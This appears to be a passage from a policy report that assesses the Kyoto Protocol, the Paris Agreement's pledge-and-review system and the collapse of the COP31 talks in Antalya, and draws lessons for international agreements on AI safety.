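| United States | 93 | Never ratified |
| Canada | 94 | Left in December 2012 |
| Japan | 94 | Emitted too much, but bought enough credits to comply |
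| Russia and Ukraine | 100 | Stayed far below the limit because their economies had collapsed |
| Australia | 108 | Ratified only in 2007, and met its limit |
| China and India | None | Ratified as developing countries |

A country that emitted more than its limit could buy permits from one that had some to spare. Through the Clean Development Mechanism, it could also pay for a project that cut emissions in a developing country, such as a wind farm, and count the credits towards its own target. A third scheme covered projects in other countries with targets. Since a tonne of CO2 does the same harm wherever it comes from, trading should lead countries to make the cheapest cuts first. The treaty allowed trading only as a supplement to cuts at home, but it set no numerical limit.

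### Why the penalty bit no one

In 2001, governments agreed that a country that exceeded its emissions limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, and could not sell permits in the meantime. A country 100 million tonnes over its limit would lose 130 million permits after 2012.

A country that missed its target could escape the consequences in three ways. Penalties could be binding only if governments amended the treaty, which they never did. The deduction for missing a target was taken from the country's next target, and no country could be given a new target without its written consent, so it could hold out for a looser one or refuse one altogether. A country could also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice once it had been a member for three years.

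Canada's emissions in 2009 were about 17% above the 1990 level, although its target was 6% below. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw from the protocol, and said that staying in would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, 16 days before the commitment period ended. No other country needed to withdraw, because the rest either met their limits or bought enough credits. Game theorists have closely studied whether treaties in general can hold without an outside enforcer.

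### The countries without limits

In July 1997, four months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions in the same period. Ratification requires 67 of the Senate's 100 votes. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

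His decision gave Russia great bargaining power. The protocol could take effect only once the ratifying countries included Annex I members responsible for 55% of that group's CO2 emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36% and Russia for 17%. Without the United States, the remaining members accounted for 64%, and losing Russia as well would have left only 47%, too little to meet the threshold. Russia ratified in November 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

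Emissions grew fastest in countries without binding targets, and China overtook the United States as the largest emitter around 2007. Aichele and Felbermayr report that annual world CO2 emissions rose by 7.2 billion tonnes between 1995 and 2007. Kyoto called for a total cut of about one billion tonnes a year, including the United States' share, so even full compliance would have offset only a small part of that rise.

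### Permits and credits that cut nothing

Industry in the former Soviet bloc collapsed soon after 1990, the baseline year for the protocol's emissions limits. By 1997, Russia and Ukraine were clearly going to have far more permits than they needed. Negotiators called the surplus "hot air" because a country that bought these permits would be paying for emissions cuts that had already happened when factories closed.

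Using the final accounts, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* that the 36 countries that took full part beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes of CO2e a year. Surplus allowances known as hot air made up 2.2 billion of that, and generous rules on counting forests contributed another 0.4 billion. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the margin would have been about 1 billion smaller. Shishlov and colleagues stress that adjusting for any one of these factors would still leave the group within its limit, but hot air and the forest rules together come to 2.6 billion tonnes, slightly more than the whole margin.

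Project credits were a smaller problem, at 0.3 billion tonnes a year, but did more harm per tonne. Each credit let a rich country emit an extra tonne, so total emissions rose if the project would have gone ahead without the money, and nobody could observe whether it would have. The most notorious projects destroyed HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant. A tonne of it counted as 11,700 tonnes of CO2 and cost little to burn, so some factories could earn more from destroying the gas than from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to produce more of both. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013. In 2016, Martin Cames and colleagues at Germany's Öko-Institut judged that 85% of the projects they examined were unlikely to have produced additional cuts of the size claimed.

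### Did the targets reduce emissions at all?

A country can meet its Kyoto target without trying to cut emissions, so compliance alone doesn't show that the treaty worked. To measure Kyoto's effect, researchers have to estimate what its members would have emitted without it, and they disagree about how.

Aichele and Felbermayr compared average emissions in 1997–2000 with those in 2004–2007 for 40 countries, some with targets and some without. Governments that expected their emissions to fall may have been more willing to ratify, which would make Kyoto look more effective than it was. To correct for this, they used membership of the International Criminal Court as a stand-in for having a Kyoto target, because countries that join the court also tend to accept targets, but joining has no obvious direct effect on emissions. They found that targets cut domestic emissions by about 7%.

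However, they found no fall in members' carbon footprints, which count the emissions caused by everything a country consumes, including imports. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 17 percentage points. If this is right, Kyoto mostly moved emissions to countries without limits, a problem called carbon leakage. It is hard to be sure, because most members ratified in 2002, just after China joined the World Trade Organization, and they would have bought more Chinese goods anyway.

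Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, found that the binding targets had almost no effect on emissions. For each of 15 Western countries, they built a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of places without targets, chosen so that its emissions followed the same path as the country's before ratification. Any later gap between the country and its twin is the estimated effect. They built one set of twins from other countries and another from American states, then ran the same test on places without targets to see how large a gap could arise by chance. In the main results, emissions were significantly below the twin's only in Belgium in 2005. Emissions in Finland, Norway and Spain were significantly above their twins' for several years.

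Some of the twins built from American states are odd. Portugal's is just Nevada, and Spain's is 93% Nevada and 7% Delaware, though leaving out both states hardly changed the results. A more serious weakness is that the twins built from other countries typically missed real emissions by 5% to 19% even before ratification, so an effect of 7% could easily go unnoticed. The data also stop in 2010, halfway through the period when the limits applied.

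Almer and Winkler think the studies that found cuts of 7% to 10% made two mistakes. The studies didn't account for emissions in countries with and without targets already diverging before 1997, and by including eastern Europe they credited Kyoto with the effects of the Soviet collapse. Almer and Winkler illustrate those effects with Poland, where by 2000 the gap in emissions between the country and its twins was 42% to 63% of its 1989 emissions. The second criticism applies less to Aichele and Felbermayr, whose data begin in 1995, when most of the collapse was over.

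Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method but studied industrialized countries as a group. She estimated that their emissions were about 7% lower than they would have been without Kyoto. In an interview for Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, she argued that studying countries one at a time misses the effect of a collective agreement. Pooling countries makes a small average effect easier to detect, but finding a fair comparison is still difficult.

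*International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026), the newest estimate, found that CO2 emissions were about 9% lower after ratification, using data for 197 countries from 1990 to 2020. But it counted ratification by every country, including Fiji, the Maldives and China, which had no target to meet, so it is weak evidence about the effect of binding limits.

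It seems most plausible that Kyoto cut domestic emissions by a few per cent, with an unknown share of that cut lost to leakage. One piece of evidence is the carbon market that the EU opened in 2005, partly to meet its Kyoto target. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the market cut CO2 emissions by 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8%, between 2008 and 2016. Almer and Winkler's method would probably have missed a cut of that size.

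### What Kyoto left behind

The best defence of Kyoto is that its members did what they had promised. Only nine of the 36 countries emitted more than their limits, mostly by small margins, and all nine bought enough permits or credits to comply. The 2008 financial crisis and the modest targets made compliance easier.

Members also learned to measure their emissions. At least a year before the commitment period began, each country with a target had to set up a national system for estimating its emissions using methods the IPCC had accepted. It also had to submit the results for expert review. Governments built registries to track permits transferred between countries. Maamoun argues that Kyoto also exposed problems such as hot air and leakage, which later negotiators could try to avoid.

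The second round of targets went worse than the first. Talks on them began in 2005, seven years before the first period ended, as the protocol required. In Doha in 2012 the remaining members agreed to cut emissions to 18% below 1990 levels over 2013–2020, but Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined new targets. The Doha amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the members, and it took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

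### A framework convention for AI

Several researchers want to use the same two-stage method for AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews their proposals. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas fear that a separate treaty for each problem would fragment the law, and prefer one convention covering safety, research, technical standards and the sharing of benefits. To keep the convention from being too vague, they would list the protocols in advance with dates for negotiating them, agree at the start on how to verify compliance, and offer members access to markets as a reason to join. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest nine protocols. They would confine AI above a "tolerable" level of risk to a joint international laboratory, and forbid anything above an "unacceptable" level until people know how to control it.

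In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries, adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights and democracy, the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty excludes national defence and gives members some choice over how to apply it to private companies, so it does little about the dangers of frontier models.

Kyoto's history suggests that setting dates for negotiating protocols would help less than Villalobos and Maas hope. Climate negotiators mostly kept to their timetables, and adopted the protocol less than three years after Berlin. The delay came afterwards, as countries decided whether to ratify it. Sixteen years passed between the UNFCCC and the first year of binding limits, but some AI forecasters expect machines to replace whole research staffs in 2027. Scholefield and colleagues cite advice to revise compute thresholds as often as every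 couple of months, because better algorithms need less compute for the same ability. A threshold fixed in a treaty would soon be out of date, as Russia's 1990 baseline was.

The UNFCCC classified countries by their position in 1992, and negotiators were still fighting over that classification two decades later. An AI convention could instead attach duties to any developer whose model passes a threshold, wherever the developer is based. A country would then have obligations as soon as it built its first frontier model, and no one would have to reopen the treaty.

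The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of slow ratification. A two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries binds every member. This let them bring forward the end of CFCs quickly. A similar rule for AI would require the United States and China to let other governments tighten the rules on their leading companies, and neither country accepted anything similar for its emissions.

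## What has the Paris Agreement's pledge-and-review delivered?

Kyoto's first limits were due to expire in 2012, and governments had planned to agree on what would follow by the end of the Copenhagen summit in December 2009. About 120 heads of state and government attended. The United States would not accept binding limits unless China did, and China and India refused to accept any.

On the summit's last day, President Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa worked out a short text, the Copenhagen Accord. It named 2°C as the limit for warming and had two blank tables attached, one for richer and one for developing countries. Governments had until 31 January 2010 to enter whatever they were willing to do. Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others objected, partly because a small group had written the text without them, so the conference "took note" of it instead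 of adopting it. Most observers called the summit a failure.

Governments filled in the tables anyway. *Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcomes* (de Silva and Tenreyro, 2021) counts about 100 countries that proposed targets or actions. They produced 82% of world emissions, compared with 24% for the countries with Kyoto limits. A year later, in Cancún, governments brought the pledges into the UN process, and in 2013 they invited every country to prepare a pledge for the next treaty. Most had done so before the Paris talks in December 2015, so negotiators there did not have to bargain over national numbers.

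### How the Paris cycle works

Members of the Paris Agreement aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The 1.5°C figure came out of talks after Copenhagen, when a review found that 2°C was not safe. Every five years each country submits a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and under the treaty each pledge should go further than the last. Two years before most new pledges are due, governments carry out the global stocktake, which does not grade individual countries. In the first stocktake, which ended in Dubai in 2023, governments acknowledged that they were off course and called for a transition away from fossil fuels.

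The treaty's binding obligations are mostly procedural. A country must submit an NDC, take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and report on its emissions and progress, but it does not have to achieve the NDC. A committee can look into missing reports but cannot penalize countries.

American law was one reason for this. In the last hours at Paris, US lawyers noticed that the draft said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, where they had expected "should". The French hosts treated the word as a typing error and changed it. Carbon Brief explains that Obama could then join without the Senate's consent, on the argument that the agreement imposed no binding obligations that required it. In 2025 the International Court of Justice read the treaty more strictly, advising that countries have to aim for the highest ambition they can manage.

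### The gap between pledges and the goal

Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025. By the end of September 2025, only 60 members, which produce 63% of world emissions, had a 2035 pledge, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). In October 2026, about a third of countries had not submitted theirs.

UNEP, the UN's environment programme, compares pledges with the temperature goal every year. Its October 2026 report put emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2e, give or take 5.5 billion, which is too close to the 2024 level to show whether emissions have peaked. CO2 from fossil fuels rose again, but this was offset by a drop in emissions from land use, partly because less forest burned. Emissions growth has slowed to an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, from 1.7% between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Over the past decade, 63 countries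 cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, and 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion. These country totals and the figures in this table come from UNEP's summary, reprinted on a blog as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

| Cut in world emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if countries meet them in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
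| Path that stays below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| 1.5°C path with the least overshoot | 18% | 45% |

"Overshoot" means that warming passes 1.5°C and later comes back down. UNEP now considers this unavoidable. On the best remaining path, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C. Bringing it back down would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century, which may not be possible.

The change of path makes the shortfall in pledges look smaller than it is. In 2035, the pledges would fall 16 billion tonnes short of the new path, compared with 25 billion tonnes short of the 1.5°C path that UNEP used a year earlier. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who worked on the report, points out that the gap shrank because the benchmark got worse.

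UNEP expects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries meet their latest pledges in full, and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected 2.3–2.5°C under the pledges and the same 2.8°C under current policies. If countries also keep their long-term promises to reach net zero, UNEP now expects 2.1°C, which is also higher than the previous year's projection. Rogelj attributes that increase mainly to the United States abandoning climate policies.

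### How much did Paris change?

Projections of warming made before Paris were much higher. According to Climate Action Tracker's *Historical Progress*, a running assessment by two research institutes, the policies in force in 2015 would have led to 3.6°C of warming by 2100. The estimate had fallen to 2.7°C by 2021 and was 2.7°C again in November 2026. UNEP also finds that projected warming has fallen by about 1°C since 2015.

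Projected warming has fallen by a degree for several reasons, and Paris may be only one of them. Solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasters expected, and fossil fuels grew more slowly than predicted ten years ago, partly because of climate policy and partly because equipment became cheaper. Changes in modelling methods also accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement UNEP reported in 2025. Roger Pielke, in *The Paris Delusion*, goes further and rejects the claim that climate policy explains the lower projections.

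One way to look for an effect is to follow carbon intensity, the CO2 emitted per dollar of economic output. Emissions can be broken down as:

CO2 emissions = population × output per person × carbon intensity

Governments do not want to shrink population or GDP per person, so climate policy works mainly on carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of GDP. *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?*, by researchers who forecast all three statistically, reports that carbon intensity fell by about 3% a year from 2015 to 2024, compared with roughly 1% a year from 1960 to 2015. That is a big change, but if the world economy grows by 3% a year, it only keeps emissions level. The Royal Statistical Society's *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?* notes that the same study's projection of warming fell by just 0.2°C.

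*We'll Always Have Paris*, from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses data from 2006 to 2023 and finds no global effect. Among the 20 largest emitters, 14 cut their carbon intensity faster after Paris than before, but the other six, including China, produced slightly more of the world's CO2. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If carbon intensity was already falling faster in the decade before Paris than its average since 1960, Paris would look effective only against the longer baseline. The shorter baseline seems the better test of the treaty, though neither can show what would have happened without it.

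The OECD's *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years* asked people to imagine a world without the agreement and collected 70 responses from government experts and 178 from others. Officials' agreement that cutting emissions was a national priority rose from about 66% for 2015 to 84% for 2024, and they thought it would have stayed between 50% and 60% without the treaty. Respondents outside government thought the treaty had mostly kept attention from fading and had done less to raise ambition. These are opinions, many from people who work on climate policy for a living. Still, the view that the treaty mostly sustained attention is believable and fits the record since 2021. If each round of pledges were pushing the next one up, the 2035 round should have lowered the warming projections. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) finds that it left projected warming under the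 2030 and 2035 targets unchanged at 2.6°C.

### Binding targets and pledges compared

A climate agreement can fail because too few countries join, because they promise too little, or because they break their promises. De Silva and Tenreyro converted the targets under all three agreements into tonnes, measured from emissions at the start of each period.

| | Kyoto, 2005–2012 | Copenhagen, 2010–2020 | Paris, first pledges, 2014–2030 |
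|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with targets or actions | 37 | about 100 | 188 |
| Share of world emissions | 24% | 82% | 99% |
| Cut promised unconditionally | None; a 7.2% rise (5.5% cut without Russia) | 4.3% | 7.2% |
| Cut promised if others help or act too | Not applicable | 10.2% | 13.7% |
| Compliance | Met by the group as a whole | 21 countries had met their targets by 2018, 35 had not | Not yet due |

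Paris's pledge-and-review clearly attracted more countries than the Kyoto Protocol did. Which treaty promised deeper cuts depends on the measure. Kyoto's members, excluding Russia, promised to cut their emissions by about 0.8% a year from 2005, and the unconditional pledges under Paris were for about half that rate. But the promised cuts total 2.8 billion tonnes under Paris and 400 million under Kyoto, because so many more countries joined Paris.

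Under either design, compliance is weaker evidence of progress than one might hope, because some targets are easy to meet. Most of the countries that had met their Copenhagen targets by 2018 had promised only to limit how much their emissions grew. Of the ten largest emitters, only Germany, Japan and Russia had met theirs by then, though the pandemic probably helped others do so in 2020. Rogelj sees the same pattern in the current pledges, where the countries on track typically set targets weaker than the path they were already on. Russia's Kyoto target was also weaker than its existing path.

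A 2022 survey of more than 800 climate policy experts, by David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg, is more encouraging. The experts rated the boldest pledges, above all the European Union's, as the most likely to be kept. If they are right, ambitious pledges can also be credible. But the survey measured expectations, and most of the first Paris targets aren't due until 2030.

de Silva and Tenreyro also tried to estimate whether signing made a difference, by giving more weight to signers and non-signers that resembled each other. Countries that signed up to Kyoto or Copenhagen cut their emissions relative to those that did not, and having a numerical target helped further. They found no effect from Paris. Their data stop in 2018, two years after it took effect, so this is weak evidence against it, and other methods have given quite different answers even for Kyoto.

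### Does review make anyone give more?

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, doubted from the start that peer pressure would do much. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2016) tested this in a laboratory. Players chose a collective target, announced individual pledges, and then made real contributions to a common good. In some versions, they could also express approval or disapproval of one another's pledges and contributions. This review raised targets and pledges more than contributions. Where average contributions rose, they rose only slightly.

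Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, likewise found that pledge-and-review did not improve cooperation, though it could act as a safeguard. Bård Harstad's theoretical paper *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018) gives a reason to expect weak results. In his model, each party sets its own contribution, and the others then accept or reject the whole set. Because the others must accept, each party takes some account of their interests, but the weight given to those interests varies from one pledge to the next, so a different set of pledges could make every party better off. Yet in a laboratory test of a simplified version, cooperation improved in every setting, apparently because willing players could use a pledge to find out whether others were willing too, without taking a risk.

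The real pledges followed much the same pattern as those in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, although its players were students playing for small sums and no experiment can reproduce a decade of domestic politics. Governments agreed on a stricter temperature goal than before, but they set targets too weak to meet it and have not done enough to meet even those targets.

### A treaty that is cheap to leave

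The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Members could not give notice of withdrawal in the first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, so the first exit took effect only in November 2020, the day after President Trump lost the election. President Biden began the process of rejoining on his first day in office, and it took 30 days. Trump ordered a second exit in January 2025, which took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Climate Resource's *One year on* (2026).

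On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the UNFCCC, the IPCC and IPBES (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). No other country had ever announced that it would leave the UNFCCC. Withdrawal takes effect a year after written notice to the UN, and it is harder to undo than leaving the Paris Agreement. The Senate approved the convention by 92 votes to 0 in 1992, but lawyers disagree about whether that consent would still allow a future president to rejoin. Only parties to the UNFCCC can be in the Paris Agreement.

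The US withdrawal has a modest direct effect on projected warming. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the US targets adds 0.06–0.07°C by 2100. The US normally paid about 22% of the treaty secretariat's core budget, though Michael Bloomberg and other donors promised to cover the shortfall. Joanna Depledge, who studies the negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that cooperation would not collapse with 195 members instead of 196, but that a US exit ten years earlier would have been a serious threat. Others worried that governments reluctant to act would use the American absence as an excuse.

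The pledge system is not the only cause of this. Kyoto had the same notice periods for withdrawal, which Canada used to leave, and the United States never ratified it. Paris made it easy for a president who lacked Senate support to join, so the next president could leave just as easily.

### What would governments pledge about AI?

Villalobos and Maas, and separately Cass-Beggs and colleagues, propose framework conventions that would lead to protocols with common rules. Under an AI version of the Paris Agreement, each government would instead choose its own commitments, publish them and face regular review. Companies have already tried part of this. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to write and publish their own safety limits.

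Governments would first have to decide what to pledge on AI. Even emissions pledges were hard to compare. Canada promised a 30% cut from 2005 levels, China a cut in CO2 per unit of output, and Trinidad and Tobago a cut in transport emissions compared with a forecast. Of the 151 countries' numerical Paris targets, de Silva and Tenreyro could convert 117 into tonnes of emissions. AI risk has no equivalent of a tonne. Governments could pledge laws that require testing before release, security standards for model weights, prompt reporting of accidents, or money for safety research. A reviewer could check whether a government had done these things, but could not add them up and compare the total with what safety requires, which is the purpose of a stocktake.

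The UN AI Panel could review collective progress on AI pledges each year, since a five-year cycle would be far too slow. Judging individual countries would be harder. In climate policy, outside groups such as Climate Action Tracker do much of this, and they don't depend on governments' cooperation. When the United States stopped reporting its emissions, Robbie Andrew of the Norwegian institute CICERO said that outsiders could still get close to the official CO2 figures because the country publishes detailed energy data. But reviewers of AI pledges would need access to developers' unreleased models, and governments would have to agree to that access.

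Near-universal membership, the greatest success of the Paris Agreement, matters less for AI. Most AI computing power is in the United States and China, so 188 pledges would achieve little if those two countries promised nothing serious. Partial compliance is also more dangerous with AI. A country that misses its climate target by a tenth adds slightly to warming, but a single AI developer that skips a test could cause most of the harm by itself.

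Pledges can be put in place quickly. Governments submitted theirs under the Copenhagen Accord within weeks, and the Paris Agreement took effect in under a year, while the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven. For AI, governments could start with pledges while they negotiate a firmer agreement, and make the procedural parts binding, above all reporting and access for outside testers. An American pledge might still last only until the next president, unless Congress made it law.

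## Why do climate summits decide so little, and are AI summits different?

Governments present their climate pledges and negotiate the Paris Agreement's detailed rules at yearly UN summits called COPs. Nearly 200 governments take part, and in practice a few can block almost any decision because the governments have never agreed on voting rules.

### Deciding without a vote

Before the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, negotiators drafted rules of procedure. Many governments wanted to allow a two-thirds vote if they couldn't reach consensus, but Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters insisted on consensus. The COP never adopted the rules, so at each meeting since, governments have applied the draft without rule 42, which covers voting.

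Consensus means roughly that nobody formally objects, and whoever presides decides whether that is the case. In Cancún in 2010, Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, who was presiding, declared agreement over Bolivia's protests and said that consensus did not give one country a veto. In Doha two years later, the conference's Qatari president brought down the gavel while Russia was trying to speak, and India complained of similar treatment in Baku in 2024. A president can overrule one isolated country this way, but can hardly overrule a bloc.

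The blogger Goodfellow (2026) argues in *Chris Bowen should put COP voting reform on the table* that governments get the text weakened before the final session by threatening to block a decision. Some threats come later. In Glasgow in 2021, the draft called for a phase-out of coal power that lacks carbon capture. India and China objected in the last hours, and the adopted text called for a phase-down with no deadline.

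### Hosts and lobbyists

The COP presidency rotates among five regions, and the host has power because it chooses whom to consult and when to release a draft. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates gave the job to Sultan Al Jaber, the head of its national oil company. Yet at the summit he led in Dubai, governments called for a transition away from fossil fuels for the first time, so an oil-producing host doesn't guarantee a weak text.

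Türkiye and Australia both wanted to host COP31, and for a long time neither would withdraw. IISD's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records that governments at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, agreed that Türkiye would host and the two countries would share the presidency. Türkiye's environment minister, Murat Kurum, presided over the conference, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations.

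COPs have also grown, from about 4,000 people in Berlin in 1995 to about 84,000 in Dubai. For Antalya, *COP31 fosil yakıt şirketleriyle dolu!* (2026), from the Turkish site Enternasyonal Dayanışma, gives more than 92,000 registrations, and Berwyn's *UN’s COP31 Climate Conference Fizzles Out as Global Policy Divides Deepen* (2026) mentions more than 100,000 participants.

Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of about 450 campaign groups, counts the fossil fuel lobbyists at climate summits. It found 503 people linked to fossil fuel interests in Glasgow, 2,456 in Dubai and about 1,600 in Belém, where they made up roughly one participant in 25. Part of the increase between Glasgow and Dubai probably came from a new rule that made people disclose whom they worked for. The Antalya figures aren't comparable, because the coalition counted only organizations with poor records on climate policy. Its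 report *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) lists 103 of these organizations, with 203 delegates on badges from non-governmental organizations, 222 on spare badges that governments hand out and 31 on countries' official delegations. Sabido (2026) says in *EU governments at COP31* that European governments brought hundreds of fossil fuel lobbyists to the previous three COPs.

A headcount is weak evidence of influence. The 425 people on those two kinds of badge were less than half a per cent of everyone registered, and Saudi Arabia has little need for lobbyists because it can object in its own name. Access to the presidency matters more. Negotiators from several regions told Reuters that Saudi officials had unusually close access to both co-presidencies in Antalya (BNN Bloomberg, *OPEC blames EU for COP31 collapse*, 2026). Saudi Arabia did not respond, and Kurum said that the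 presidents had engaged with everyone.

### The pact that failed in Antalya

Bowen wanted COP31 to end with a "cover decision", a political text that sums up the meeting and signals what countries should do next. No treaty requires one. Delegates waited from Thursday 19 November until the early hours of Sunday for a draft. By then, the talks had run well past their scheduled end.

Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, describes the final draft of the "Antalya Pact". The draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal while acknowledging that temperatures would pass it. It aimed to get 35% of the world's final energy from electricity by 2035 and to expand carbon capture to billions of tonnes. It did not mention fossil fuels, although its preamble recalled the whole Dubai agreement from three years earlier, which contains the commitment on them.

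At least 32 countries rejected the draft, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026). They included the European Union's members, Britain, Norway, Panama, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands. For some, restoring the missing words would not have been enough. *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) quotes the Marshall Islands' delegate, who called the text "the worst possible response to overshoot" and objected that it would help oil and gas. The summit, the longest COP ever held, was therefore the first since Copenhagen to end without an overall agreement.

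### Who blocked it?

European governments blame the oil exporters. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) reports that OPEC members led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, refused any language on fossil fuels. According to Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #7* (2026), Bowen later told Australian television that the Saudi position had been "these words must be out". Saudi Arabia had an obvious financial motive. Muser Press' *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026) notes that oil supplied 52% of Saudi public income in the first nine months of 2026, and that the IMF expected the economy to shrink by 3.3% because of the war in the region. Under another president, the United States might have argued for or against language on fossil fuels, but it sent no delegation.

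OPEC's secretary general, Haitham Al Ghais, replied that the oil producers "were not the Parties that walked out". Third World Network, a campaign group close to many developing-country negotiators, also blames Europe. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) write that the EU threatened to leave unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, and that many developing countries would have accepted the pact even though it was weak on money. In *Global Leaders Fail to Agree on a Path Forward on Climate Change*, Kurmelovs (2026) reports that some countries in the global South called the EU hypocritical for demanding a phase-out while refusing to pay for one.

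Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. The oil exporters vetoed a text with the words in it, and the EU and its allies vetoed the text without them. The dispute is about which side spoke for most countries, and the European case is weaker than it sounds. The Parliament's briefing says that more than 130 countries refused the pact, about four times the number of objectors that Carbon Brief could confirm. Chatterjee and Kung trace the figure of 130 to an EU claim about support for a "roadmap", a plan for carrying out the Dubai transition, and say that groups containing more than 100 developing countries opposed putting it in the decision. Their sources are anonymous, but countries split in a similar way a year earlier in Belém. More than 80 reportedly backed a roadmap there, and Health Policy Watch's *COP30 ends with plans to make more plans* counted over 100 that declined to.

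### What passed, and what a vote would change

Governments adopted many decisions on the ordinary agenda in Antalya, most of them limited or procedural. For example, they extended by three years a work programme on a "just transition" for workers and communities, and settled who would host a centre for sharing climate technology. They failed to agree on either the programme for cutting emissions faster or guidance for future NDCs. Outside the negotiations, around 80 countries signed a voluntary version of the electricity target. Electricity now makes up just over 20% of final energy, according to *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* (Paul, 2026).

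Panama warned before the last session that it would object to any outcome that left the decision rules unchanged. It wanted a simple majority to be enough when consensus fails, as in the UN General Assembly. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that on the first day in Antalya, governments again put on hold a 2011 proposal from Papua New Guinea and Mexico to allow votes as a last resort. Governments also failed to agree on a separate agenda item about decision-making, which automatically moves to next year's COP in Ethiopia. Three-quarters of the UNFCCC's members can amend it by vote if consensus fails, but an amendment binds only the countries that accept it.

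On 3 December the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, announced changes that his staff can make without a vote. According to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026), the staff will advise summit presidencies more closely, try to continue each summit's work at the next, and pay more attention to whether countries carry out what they have already agreed.

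Majority voting might not give its supporters what they want. If Chatterjee and Kung are right about the numbers, a simple majority in Antalya could have adopted the carbon capture target, with no mention of fossil fuels, over the objections of the Marshall Islands. Outvoted countries could also ignore the result because, unlike members of the Montreal Protocol, they would not have agreed in advance to be bound by votes.

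### The argument about money

The dispute over fossil fuels rests on an older one about who should pay. The UNFCCC's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities doesn't settle it, because countries rank differently depending on how one counts emissions, as the Global Carbon Project's 2024 figures for CO2 from fossil fuels show.

| | Share of emissions since 1850 | Share in 2023 | Tonnes per person in 2023 |
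|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 13% | about 14 |
| European Union | 17% | 7% | about 5.5 |
| China | 15% | 31% | about 8 |
| India | 3% | 8% | about 2 |

Developing countries point to the first and last columns. Rich countries produced much of the total since 1850 while they were getting rich, and the average Indian still emits about a seventh as much as the average American. Rich countries point to the middle column. They add that the list of countries obliged to pay dates from 1992 and omits China and Gulf states that are now richer than some countries on it.

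In Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. By the OECD's count they raised $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022, so they met the goal two years late. Most of the public money was loans, which the OECD counts at face value. The charity Oxfam counts only grants and what borrowers save compared with a commercial loan, and puts the true value for 2022 at $28–35 billion. Donors point out that a solar farm can earn the money to repay a loan, but a sea wall usually earns nothing.

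In Baku in 2024, governments set a goal of $300 billion a year in climate finance by 2035, with rich countries "taking the lead" and others free to contribute. They also called on everyone, including private investors, to work towards $1.3 trillion, the amount developing countries had asked for. India's delegate called the deal an optical illusion. In Belém, governments called for finance for adaptation, meaning help with living in a warmer climate, to triple by 2035. The least developed countries had asked for $120 billion by 2030, according to OGN News. In Antalya, governments could not agree on the starting figure to triple.

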